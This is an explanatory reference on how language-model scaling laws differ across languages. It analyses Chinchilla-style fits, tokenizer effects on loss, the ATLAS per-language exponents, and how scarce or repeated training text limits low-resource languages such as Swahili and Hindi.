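# Multilingual scaling laws and how they differ from English scaling curves

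## What a scaling curve is and how two languages' curves can differ

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that predicts a language model's performance from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computation used in training. Researchers train many small models, measure their performance, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger models that haven't been trained yet. Most published curves come from English text, and they may not accurately predict how the same model will improve in Hindi or Swahili.

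### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the pieces that a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into using a fixed vocabulary. In well-known models, that vocabulary has about 32,000 to 256,000 entries. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into fragments. It can split text in a script that the vocabulary barely covers into single characters or even bytes.

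The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A multilingual model is pretrained on text in several languages, and a language's sampling share is the fraction of the training tokens that come from it.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on, so lower is better. It is the average, over all the tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a chance of about one in seven.

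### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the approach that later scaling studies followed. They trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. When neither data nor computation limited a model, its loss fell as a power of its parameter count, N, with an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Similar power laws held for training tokens, D, and for computation, C. They also gave the usual estimate of training computation, C ≈ 6ND, which counts two arithmetic operations per parameter to run the model on each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

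Kaplan and colleagues' formulas included no minimum loss, so they implied that a large enough model would reach a loss of zero. The researchers acknowledged that the trend had to flatten before then. They also warned that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and tokenizer and had no fundamental meaning, which matters a good deal when more than one language is involved.

The practical advice in 2020 was to build big. Given ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and feed it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

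L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite sample of text for a limited number of steps. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together, the two terms make up the excess loss.

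Hoffmann and colleagues found that minimizing L for a fixed amount of computation means scaling parameters and tokens in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their finding, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

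Dividing 1.4 trillion tokens by 70 billion parameters gives the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colored dots in a published chart. They found that Hoffmann's formula, with its published constants, fitted those runs badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and a proper refit brought the ratio back to around 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 under all three.

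So the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter still holds for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and developers who expect heavy use train smaller models for far longer. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount. The best ratio also depends on the data, and Besiroglu and colleagues point to work in which higher-quality data lowered it. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in another language, where the data differ and a token may hold much less text.

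Most research on scaling laws has been on English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found only one report on a proprietary lab's model, the Llama 3 report, that discussed multilingual scaling laws, and it did so briefly. Researchers' habit of working in English is probably part of the reason, and the shortage of text in other languages must be another. Chinchilla's method needs hundreds of training runs on text that never repeats, with up to 500 billion tokens in a single run. Of the six languages whose curves *ATLAS* fitted, only English and Russian had that much text in the web collection it used.

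### Why the floor has to come off first

When a scaling law's formula includes a floor, only the excess loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, though people often describe the whole law that way. If training text is unlimited, the last term vanishes and L − E = A/N^α. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, a straight line with slope −α. The logarithm of L itself does not separate in this way, because L is the sum of E and A/N^α.

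The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478) show the difference:

| Parameters | Loss | Fall in loss from row above | Excess loss | Fall in excess loss from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.61 | | 0.80 | |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 17% | 0.36 | 55% |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 9% | 0.16 | 55% |
| 100 billion | 1.89 | 4% | 0.07 | 55% |

Each tenfold increase removes the same 55% of the excess loss, which is the loss above the floor E, so the excess loss forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. A plot of the raw loss makes progress look as if it is gradually stopping. The excess-loss line levels off if the estimate of E is too low and bends downward if it is too high.

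A small difference in the exponent matters more as scale increases. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in scale leaves 10^−0.3, or 50%, of the excess loss. With 0.2, it leaves 63%. After a thousandfold increase, the figures are 13% and 25%, so if two languages started with the same excess loss, one now has twice as much as the other. Halving the excess loss takes a tenfold increase in scale with an exponent of 0.3 and a 32-fold increase with 0.2.

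Exponents are also hard to estimate, because a fit can offset a change in the exponent by changing the floor. Between Hoffmann's original fit and the refit, the data exponent β moved from 0.285 to 0.366 and the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, although both fits relied on the same experiments. A gap of 0.08 between two languages' exponents could therefore be real, but it needs error bars, because a faulty fitting program produced a difference that large within a single dataset.

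### Why raw loss misleads across languages

Loss is averaged per token, and tokenizers split languages differently. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) used a single tokenizer for five language families. For models with 397 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, they estimated the loss each family would reach if it made up the whole training set. The estimate was 2.829 for the Germanic family, which includes English, and 0.635 for the Indic group, which includes Hindi and Tamil. He and colleagues attribute such differences to an imbalance in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the estimates do not show that Hindi is several times easier to predict than English.

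For example, suppose a sentence has a total loss of 60 in both English and Hindi, meaning the model predicts both versions equally well. If the tokenizer splits the English version into 20 tokens and the Hindi version into 80, the loss per token is 3 in English and 0.75 in Hindi. Each Hindi token is easier to predict on average because the sentence is split into more pieces.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, proposed a repair, the vocabulary-insensitive loss. Ordinary loss averages −log p(token | context). Theirs averages

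−log [ p(token | context) / p(token) ]

where p(token) is simply how often that token occurs in the corpus. The score measures how far the model beats a crude rival that knows token frequencies and nothing else. Fragments that turn up constantly are easy for the rival as well, so the model earns little credit for them. A model that beats the rival on average scores below zero, and further below is better. Tao and colleagues designed the measure to compare vocabularies of different sizes; Longpre and colleagues took it over to compare languages.

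This score only partly removes the tokenizer's effect. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it equals the model's advantage over the frequency baseline in bits per byte, multiplied by the average number of bytes per token. A language whose text is split into shorter tokens therefore gets a lower score for the same advantage. Tao and colleagues had supported their measure by reporting a correlation of 0.989 between it and bits per byte, but the correlation fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounder.

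Bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, also has flaws. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same, but the measure favored a vocabulary of 504 entries for Hindi and one of about 117,000 for Russian. Comparisons between languages have a cruder problem. A Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character typically takes three, so the same total loss gives a lower score in Khmer.

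*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues for comparing total loss on sentences that mean the same thing, without dividing by bytes or tokens. The evidence comes from 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Scores in bits per byte had a rank correlation of −0.94 with byte count, and scores per token had a rank correlation of −0.93 with token count. Total loss per sentence had no significant correlation with any measure of length. Total loss is the best option available, but it requires translated test text, and *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that translations are still different texts. In its example, swapping one English version of a sentence for another reverses which of two models looks better.

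These problems affect a scaling curve's exponents less than its loss values. If the language, tokenizer and test text are fixed, the frequency baseline's loss is a constant, so subtracting it shifts E but leaves A, B, α and β unchanged. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens multiplies E, A and B by a common factor and also leaves the exponents unchanged. Claims about which language improves faster are therefore more reliable than claims about which has the lower loss or the lower floor.

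### Level, slope, floor and shape

A non-English curve can differ from the English one in level, slope, floor or shape. The rest of this reference groups the evidence by these four properties.

Two curves differ in level when their exponents and floor match but A or B is larger for one language. On logarithmic axes, the two lines of excess loss are parallel. If α is 0.3 and A is 20% larger in the other language, a model for that language must be about 1.8 times the size to bring the model-size penalty down to the English figure. This ratio is the same at every model size.

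When the curves differ in slope, the extra scale the other language needs to match an improvement in English grows with the size of the improvement. If English has an exponent of 0.3 and the other language 0.2, an improvement that takes a tenfold increase in scale in English takes a 32-fold increase in the other, and the ratio between their excess losses keeps widening. If the two languages start with equal excess loss, the absolute difference grows until scale has risen roughly 60-fold, then shrinks because both excess losses approach zero. The same pair of curves can therefore show a gap that is widening when measured as a ratio but closing when measured as a difference.

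When two curves have different floors, they flatten out at different heights, and no amount of scale removes the difference. A higher floor may mean that the language is inherently harder to predict, but it may equally reflect the test text or the unit of measurement, because the vocabulary-insensitive correction shifts the floor.

A difference in shape is any difference that the formula cannot produce. With positive constants, L can only fall as N and D grow, and it falls more and more slowly. Longpre and colleagues found nearly parallel curves across their six languages, except that the Hindi and Swahili curves bent upward once training began to repeat the same text. Test scores can depart further from a smooth curve, getting worse as models grow (inverse scaling) or getting worse and then recovering (U-shaped scaling).

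## How loss falls with scale in one language at a time

If English and Hindi curves have the same slope, a developer can measure it in English and reuse it for Hindi. The largest attempt to check this is ATLAS, which Longpre and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. They concluded that returns to scale are similar across languages. Yet the exponents they published for single languages range from 0.26 to 0.64, which would mean very different returns.

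### The ATLAS experiments

ATLAS consists of 774 training runs on models of about 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The text comes from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. *Fixing the Foundation*, a doctoral dissertation by one of MADLAD-400's makers (Kudugunta, 2026), reports that they read 20 documents in each of 498 candidate languages and threw out 79 of them.

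Longpre and colleagues fitted separate curves for six languages in three settings, always with a vocabulary of about 64,000 entries. In the first setting, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the training text both come from one language, and the fit uses 20 model sizes. In the second, the text still comes from one language, but the vocabulary is shared by all the languages, and the fit uses 11 model sizes. In the third, the model uses the shared vocabulary and trains on about 420 languages at once. English supplies 5% of those training tokens, most other large languages 1.4% each, and Swahili 0.7%.

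Their formula is Chinchilla's with a single exponent for both terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^α

D is also discounted when text repeats. The fits came out as follows:

| Language | Unique tokens | Own vocabulary: floor, exponent | Shared vocabulary: floor, exponent | Multilingual training: floor, exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67, 0.41 | 0.83, 0.63 | 0.00, 0.16 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.66, 0.45 | 0.00, 0.19 |
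| Russian | 705 billion | 0.82, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.49 | 0.00, 0.20 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.08, 0.46 | 1.18, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.21 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52, 0.39 | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.00, 0.18 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00, 0.26 | 0.00, 0.30 | 0.00, 0.18 |

The unit of loss is uncertain. Longpre and colleagues cite the vocabulary-insensitive loss from Tao and colleagues' paper, but that paper, *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, uses the name for both a loss measured relative to a word-frequency baseline and plain bits per character. The first is negative for any model that beats the baseline, whereas all the losses these fits predict are positive. Given this uncertainty, it is safer not to draw conclusions from Chinese having a higher loss floor than English.

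### Testing the claim of parallel curves

Taken at face value, the exponents fitted with each language's own vocabulary contradict the claim that returns to scale are similar across languages. They imply that ten times the parameters and ten times the fresh text would remove 77% of the excess loss in French, 61% in English and 45% in Swahili.

Longpre and colleagues base their claim on a chart of "optimal scaling trajectories", in which the six own-vocabulary lines look nearly parallel. A summary that Longpre and colleagues wrote for Google describes the chart as showing the best model size and data size. If so, the lines had to come out parallel. Minimizing A/N^α + B/D^α for a fixed amount of computation, and so a fixed product ND, gives

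D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

The budget does not appear on the right-hand side, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, and a plot of D against N on logarithmic axes is a straight line with a slope of one. This holds whether the exponent is 0.26 or 0.64. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law methods, that setting the two exponents equal assumes a roughly constant ratio. The lines can bend only where text starts to repeat, as they do for Hindi and Swahili.

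The closeness of the lines on the chart does provide some evidence. The own-vocabulary constants imply a best ratio of about 112 tokens per parameter in Chinese, 156 in English and 202 in Swahili, a narrow spread on logarithmic axes. But all three ratios are far above Chinchilla's 20, which is a reason to be wary of the individual constants.

A better test is to calculate the losses that the fits predict, as the next table does for the four languages with more than 40 billion unique tokens. The first two loss columns lie within the range of the experiments. The third extrapolates to a model more than twice the size of the largest one tested and assumes that the text never repeats.

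| Language and vocabulary | Exponent | 200 million parameters, 4 billion tokens | 2 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 20 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, own | 0.41 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| English, shared | 0.63 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| French, own | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| French, shared | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Russian, own | 0.63 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
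| Russian, shared | 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Chinese, own | 0.46 | 2.85 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Chinese, shared | 0.49 | 2.86 | 1.72 | 1.36 |

When each language has its own vocabulary, English and French have very different exponents, but their losses fall by almost the same amount, about 0.4, from the first column of losses to the second. That is a drop of 30% in English and 31% in French, compared with 34% in Russian and 41% in Chinese. English and French diverge only in the extrapolated column, where the loss falls by another 0.15 in English and 0.09 in French. French has the larger exponent but improves less there because its fitted floor is higher, which leaves less excess loss to remove.

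Longpre and colleagues are roughly right about what their models did, at least in English, French and Russian. Their inference that the exponents are similar is less well supported, because the fits don't show whether the exponents are alike or really range from 0.26 to 0.64.

### How the floor and the exponent trade off

Researchers have to infer the floor from how much the loss curve has begun to flatten. This flattening is hard to detect in noisy measurements, and any error in the floor causes an error in the exponent.

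For English with its own vocabulary, the estimated exponent depends heavily on the assumed loss floor. The loss falls from 1.30 to 0.92 when parameters and tokens both grow tenfold. With a floor of 0.67, the loss above the floor shrinks by a factor of about 2.6, which means an exponent of 0.41. With a floor of 0.83, the value from the shared-vocabulary fit, the exponent is about 0.74, and with a floor of zero it is 0.15. Two points aren't enough to choose between these exponents, and more points help only if they are precise enough to show the curvature.

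The ATLAS fits show this trade-off. In every language except Swahili, the setting with the highest floor also has the highest exponent, and the setting with the lowest floor has the lowest. Changing the vocabulary raises the English exponent from 0.41 to 0.63 and lowers the French one from 0.64 to 0.45. A higher fitted floor in English and a lower one in French explain both changes, whereas it would be odd for a vocabulary to make learning faster in English and slower in French by about the same amount.

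Swahili's true floor can't be zero. In bits per character, a zero floor would mean that a big enough model could predict every Swahili sentence with certainty, and measured against word frequencies, it would mean that an ideal model could do no better than a frequency table. More likely, the loss curve flattened too little for the fit to locate a floor. Since any positive floor would raise the exponent, 0.26 is best treated as a lower limit. So are most of the exponents of 0.16 to 0.21 under multilingual training, where five of the six floors are zero. We therefore can't conclude from them that multilingual training cuts the exponent to a third.

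In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. The alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computation they predicted for a given loss at larger scale.

Some of that came from the fitting program stopping short of the best solution, but better optimization doesn't solve the problem. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits certified to be within 1% of the best possible fitting error. When extrapolated 300 times beyond the training range, their predictions of the computation needed for a given loss differed by a factor of about 75. In another synthetic example, the acceptable combinations of floor, coefficient and exponent formed a long, curved region,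 along which the values could change greatly while the fit barely changed.

Longpre and colleagues give no error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated them for Chinchilla by refitting the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the 240 available. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) applied the same kind of resampling to points recovered from a Chinchilla chart. It gave an interval about 0.045 wide for β/(α + β), the exponent that governs how the best model size grows with computation. The original Chinchilla paper had reported a width of about 0.001. The central estimate stayed at 0.50, which lends some support to ATLAS's use of one exponent for both terms, at least in English.

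Until someone does this for the ATLAS runs, the difference between the two vocabularies gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Across the two, the exponent is 0.41–0.63 in English, 0.45–0.64 in French, 0.49–0.63 in Russian, 0.46–0.49 in Chinese, 0.39–0.43 in Hindi and 0.26–0.30 in Swahili. These ranges are not confidence intervals, and the narrow ones may be narrow by chance. The ranges for English, French and Russian overlap almost completely. The exponents for Hindi and Swahili are lower, but those are also the languages in which most of the training text was repeated, so a weaker response to repetition could look like a smaller exponent.

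### How fitting choices change the answer

The trade-off between floor and exponent matters more because researchers fit curves in different ways. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 28 described their curve-fitting methods and only 19 released analysis code. They also refitted three sets of English runs: the reconstructed Chinchilla data, another team's runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Nearly every choice they varied changed the resulting law.

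The fitted law depends partly on where the search for its constants starts. On the Chinchilla data, a search that started from Hoffmann's published constants ended very close to them, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. The choice of training runs also matters. When Li and colleagues dropped the largest models from their own data, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted greatly. The range of ratios in the experiments also skewed the prediction. The fitted law recommended more than 22 tokens per parameter at large budgets when they kept only runs with at least 22, and fewer than 18 when they kept only runs with 18 or fewer.

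That last result may help explain why ATLAS's constants imply well over 100 tokens per parameter. Its models trained for at least 30,000 steps. For the smallest model, that was about 16 billion tokens, or roughly 1,700 per parameter. By the end of training, all but the largest models had passed 20 tokens per parameter.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training, could also distort the curve. Li and colleagues found that the best rate for their 12-million-parameter models was four times the best rate for their 1-billion-parameter models, and that using one rate throughout could change the fitted law dramatically. Longpre and colleagues used a single base rate for every size, after preliminary tests suggested that it worked well. If that rate was too low for the small models, their loss would have been higher than it could have been, and the curve would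 look too steep.

The parameter count, N, also depends on whether it includes the table that stores a vector for each vocabulary entry. This table takes up 8.3 million of the 9.0 million parameters in ATLAS's smallest model, but under 3% of the parameters in its largest. Li and colleagues found that leaving the table out of N produced a substantially different law in one of their three datasets, and the gap grew with scale.

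Most of these choices were the same for all six languages, so they should distort the comparison between languages less than they distort any one exponent. Sneha Kudugunta, who co-wrote both *(Mis)Fitting* and ATLAS, calls scaling laws "incredibly fragile" in the dissertation.

A scaling law that predicts held-out runs well can still extrapolate poorly to larger models. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes a law for multilingual models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Its typical error was 0.037 on held-out settings similar to those used for fitting, but its error was 0.316 on a larger model with 21 billion parameters, 1.15 billion of them active per token.

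### The compute-efficiency tax

Longpre and colleagues also found that a model needs more computation to reach the same loss when its vocabulary or its training covers many languages. The increase was largest for English.

Part of the tax plausibly comes from the shared vocabulary, which divides 64,000 entries among hundreds of languages. Its makers gave almost equal weight to languages of very different sizes. Fewer entries are left for English words, so English text breaks into more tokens. Training on 40 billion tokens then covers less English text for the same compute.

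The English fits give a rough estimate of how much extra computation the shared vocabulary requires. At 2 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 0.96 with the shared vocabulary and 0.92 with the English one. Reaching 0.96 takes about twice as much computation with the shared vocabulary as with the English one. At a tenth of the parameters and tokens, the factor is about 1.6. At ten times both, the same calculation gives a factor of 28, but that figure is too unreliable to use because it comes almost entirely from the gap between two uncertain loss floors.

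Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that the score against word frequencies still depends on the tokenizer, so even the factor of two may be partly an artifact of measurement. If these fits use that score, some of the 0.04 difference in English could appear without any change in how well the model predicts text. The fits for other languages don't suggest that a shared vocabulary generally raises loss either. At the same size, the shared vocabulary adds 0.03 to the predicted loss in Chinese and very slightly lowers it in French and Russian.

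Training on many languages adds a separate tax, since most of the computation goes to text in other languages. Cross-lingual transfer offsets part of it. Longpre and colleagues attribute the larger tax on English to English gaining less from other languages than they gain from English. That is plausible for the multilingual runs, but it can't explain the tax from the vocabulary alone, because the models used to measure that tax were each trained on only one language.

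It is hard to tell from the published constants how much multilingual training raises loss. With N at 2 billion and D at 40 billion, they predict a loss of 1.14 in both English and French, compared with 0.92 for English and 0.88 for French when each has its own vocabulary and text, so the increase is slightly larger for French. But the table of constants doesn't specify whether D counts all the training tokens or only those in the language being tested. For English, a D of 40 billion could therefore mean 2 billion English tokens in a run of 40 billion, or 40 billion English tokens in a run of 800 billion. According to the Google summary, full multilingual training needs slightly more compute to reach the same quality, but the summary gives no figure.

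### Scaling laws for other single languages

In *PAGnol*, Launay, Tommasone and colleagues (2021) fitted an earlier scaling law for French, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and treating loss as a power of computation alone. They left the two largest models, whose training had been interrupted, out of the fit and added two smaller ones. Their exponent was 0.036, against Kaplan's 0.050 for English, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by 8% in French and 11% in English. They suggested that French's richer word forms and longer sentences might explain the difference, but warned that the two studies used different data, code and hardware.

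Their formula also has no term for a loss floor, so a higher floor in French would lower the fitted French exponent even if excess loss fell equally fast in both languages. French improves more slowly than English in *PAGnol* and in ATLAS's shared-vocabulary fits, but faster in ATLAS's fits where each language has its own vocabulary. This evidence doesn't establish which language has the steeper curve.

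*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) compared 35 existing models instead of training a controlled series. It extracted a common factor, mostly reflecting ability in Japanese, from their test scores. This factor had a correlation of 0.779 with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese text. That is evidence that Japanese text matters, but the models differed in many other ways, and a correlation with test scores doesn't give an exponent for loss. *M^3 Scaling Law* (2024) fits loss laws for Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili, though its main purpose is to predict the effects of repeating scarce text and mixing in other languages.

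He et al. fitted the full formula, with separate exponents for parameters and data, to each of their five language families. They needed only runs trained on text from a single family. Their results are less useful for individual languages, since the curve for the Indic family, for example, averages over Hindi, Tamil and others.

The best ratio of text to model size seems to vary between languages. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures text in bytes to avoid depending on any one tokenizer, and puts the best ratio for English at about 60 bytes per parameter. Other languages had different ratios, which correlated with how much information a byte carries in each language. Differences in A and B can cause this variation even if the exponents are the same.

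There is also a theoretical reason to think exponents might differ. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model receives more of the preceding text. Word order and word structure could plausibly affect both. The predictions closely matched the measured curves on TinyStories and WikiText, but both datasets are in English.

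## How much usable text a language has

Larger models need more training text, and most languages run out of it long before English does. The roughly parallel curves that Longpre and colleagues fitted hold only until the training text starts to repeat. After that, a curve depends on how much text the language has and how much a model gains from training on it again.

### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so dividing a language's unique tokens by 20 gives a rough estimate of the largest model a developer could train at that ratio without repeating data. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, enough for about 140 billion parameters. Its Russian text is enough for 35 billion, its French for 18 billion, its Chinese for 6 billion, its Hindi for 0.4 billion and its Swahili for 0.04 billion. The Swahili limit is smaller than 17 of the 20 model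 sizes that Longpre and colleagues trained on the language.

In practice the text runs out at smaller model sizes, because developers train small models far past the Chinchilla ratio. At Llama 3 8B's ratio of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, even the English text in MADLAD-400 would be enough to train a model of only about 1.5 billion parameters.

Newer collections are much bigger overall. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and FineWeb2 (Penedo and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1,000 languages. But a bigger total doesn't help much if a language has few web pages to collect. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) took 672 million tokens of Swahili, 435 million of Amharic, 146 million of Igbo and 96 million of Yoruba from FineWeb2. The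 Swahili figure is lower than MADLAD-400's 770 million, but the counts come from different tokenizers, so they don't show which collection has more text. The Yoruba text would be enough to train a model of about 5 million parameters.

The available text may also be less useful than its size suggests. Sedova and colleagues point out that text in low-resource languages often comes from a few kinds of sources, such as religious texts, government documents and Wikipedia. It therefore covers fewer topics than the same amount of English from the open web.

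### What repeated text is worth

A developer who runs out of text can train on it again, and each complete pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of extra passes by training more than 400 models on English, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. The first few repeats were almost as useful as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

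Repeating a small text collection during training helps a great deal but takes much more computation. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on 100 million unique tokens, which is about what filtering leaves for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian in OSCAR, an older web collection. Repeating the text and enlarging the model cut the loss by more than half compared with the best one-pass setup. The model with the lowest loss used 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as that setup and about 7,000 times as much computation.

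They also fitted a formula in which text loses value each time the model sees it. Longpre and colleagues use a simplified version. It replaces D, the number of training tokens, with an effective amount of data, S:

S = D, when D ≤ U

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], when D > U

A model trained on D tokens, U of them unique, makes D/U passes over the data, of which D/U − 1 are repeats. Every token in the first pass counts in full. After that, the next token is worth e^(−λ(D/U − 1)) of a fresh one, where λ sets how fast the value decays. This fraction is close to 1 at the start of the second pass and approaches zero as the passes add up.

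These shrinking contributions add up to a finite total, because the exponential goes to zero as D grows and S approaches U(1 + 1/λ). Muennighoff and colleagues estimated 1/λ at about 15, so the limit is about 16 times the unique text. With that value, four passes count as 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes as 10.5 times, and 100 passes as 16.0 times. Longpre and colleagues do not report their fitted λ.

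Putting the ceiling into the scaling law gives the lowest loss that a model with N parameters can reach on this text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + 1/λ)]^β

A larger model shrinks the middle term, but neither a larger model nor longer training can shrink the last one. As N grows without limit, the loss approaches E + B/[U(1 + 1/λ)]^β, so a shortage of text raises the lowest loss the language can reach.

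The next table combines the ATLAS constants for each language's own vocabulary with the 16-fold ceiling. The data term is the part of the loss that comes from having too little text.

| Language | Largest model, one pass | Largest model, four passes | Data term after one pass | Data term at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 140 billion | 560 billion | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Russian | 35 billion | 141 billion | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
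| French | 18 billion | 73 billion | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Chinese | 6.3 billion | 25 billion | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Hindi | 0.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Swahili | 0.04 billion | 0.15 billion | 1.21 | 0.59 |

By this estimate, the loss could not fall below 0.66 in Hindi, where the fitted floor is 0.52, or below 0.59 in Swahili, where the fitted floor is zero. These figures are rough, because the exponents and floors are uncertain and the 16-fold ceiling comes from English. Still, the shortage of text adds a lot to the loss in Swahili and almost nothing in English, Russian and French.

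### Why the Hindi and Swahili curves bend

The lines in the ATLAS chart of best model and data sizes are straight only while every token counts the same. Once text repeats, S grows more slowly than D, the best ratio of tokens to parameters starts to shift, and the line bends, as it does for Hindi and Swahili.

The ATLAS models trained on heavily repeated text, especially in Swahili. They trained for at least 30,000 steps, with larger batches of text for larger models. That amounts to about 20 passes over the Swahili text for the smallest models and more than 160 for the largest, compared with about 2 and 16 for Hindi. The largest models finished their first pass over the Swahili text in fewer than 200 steps, and Longpre and colleagues note that even measuring every 1,000 steps may miss the first pass. Almost all of the Swahili curve therefore reflects training on repeated text.

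Accounting for repetition matters most when predicting the loss of large models. Longpre and colleagues held out some of their models, including the largest, and predicted the loss of those models from the rest. Averaged over the six languages, Chinchilla's formula explained 68% of the variation, Muennighoff's explained 78% and ATLAS explained 88%. When they held out runs at random, all three formulas explained 92% to 94%.

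The two repetition formulas imply different ways to spend extra computation once text starts to repeat. ATLAS discounts only the data, so its formula favors putting more of the budget into parameters. Muennighoff's formula also discounts parameters beyond what the unique text can support, and their value decays faster than that of repeated text, so it favors more passes over the text. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens, their model reached a lower loss than the Chinchilla-optimal model for the same computation, with 27% fewer parameters, which supports more passes, at least in English.

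### When repetition does harm

S never falls as D grows, so under both formulas, repetition never makes a model worse. But Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss of some models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, begin to rise midway through training, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss. The researchers left this effect out of the formula because they expected regularization (techniques that stop a model from memorizing its training text) to prevent it.

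Later work suggests that the ceiling is too high. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula to one-pass runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with many passes, as if every token were new. The actual loss was higher than predicted, and each extra pass widened the gap by more than the one before. The gap was larger for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text, and a developer working in a low-resource language is likely to have both.

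The value of repeating text also seems to depend on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports, from theory and language-model experiments, that larger datasets can be repeated more times before the gains level off. If so, the gains from repeating Swahili text should level off sooner than for English, and the ceiling of 16 times the unique text that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated on English is probably too high for Swahili.

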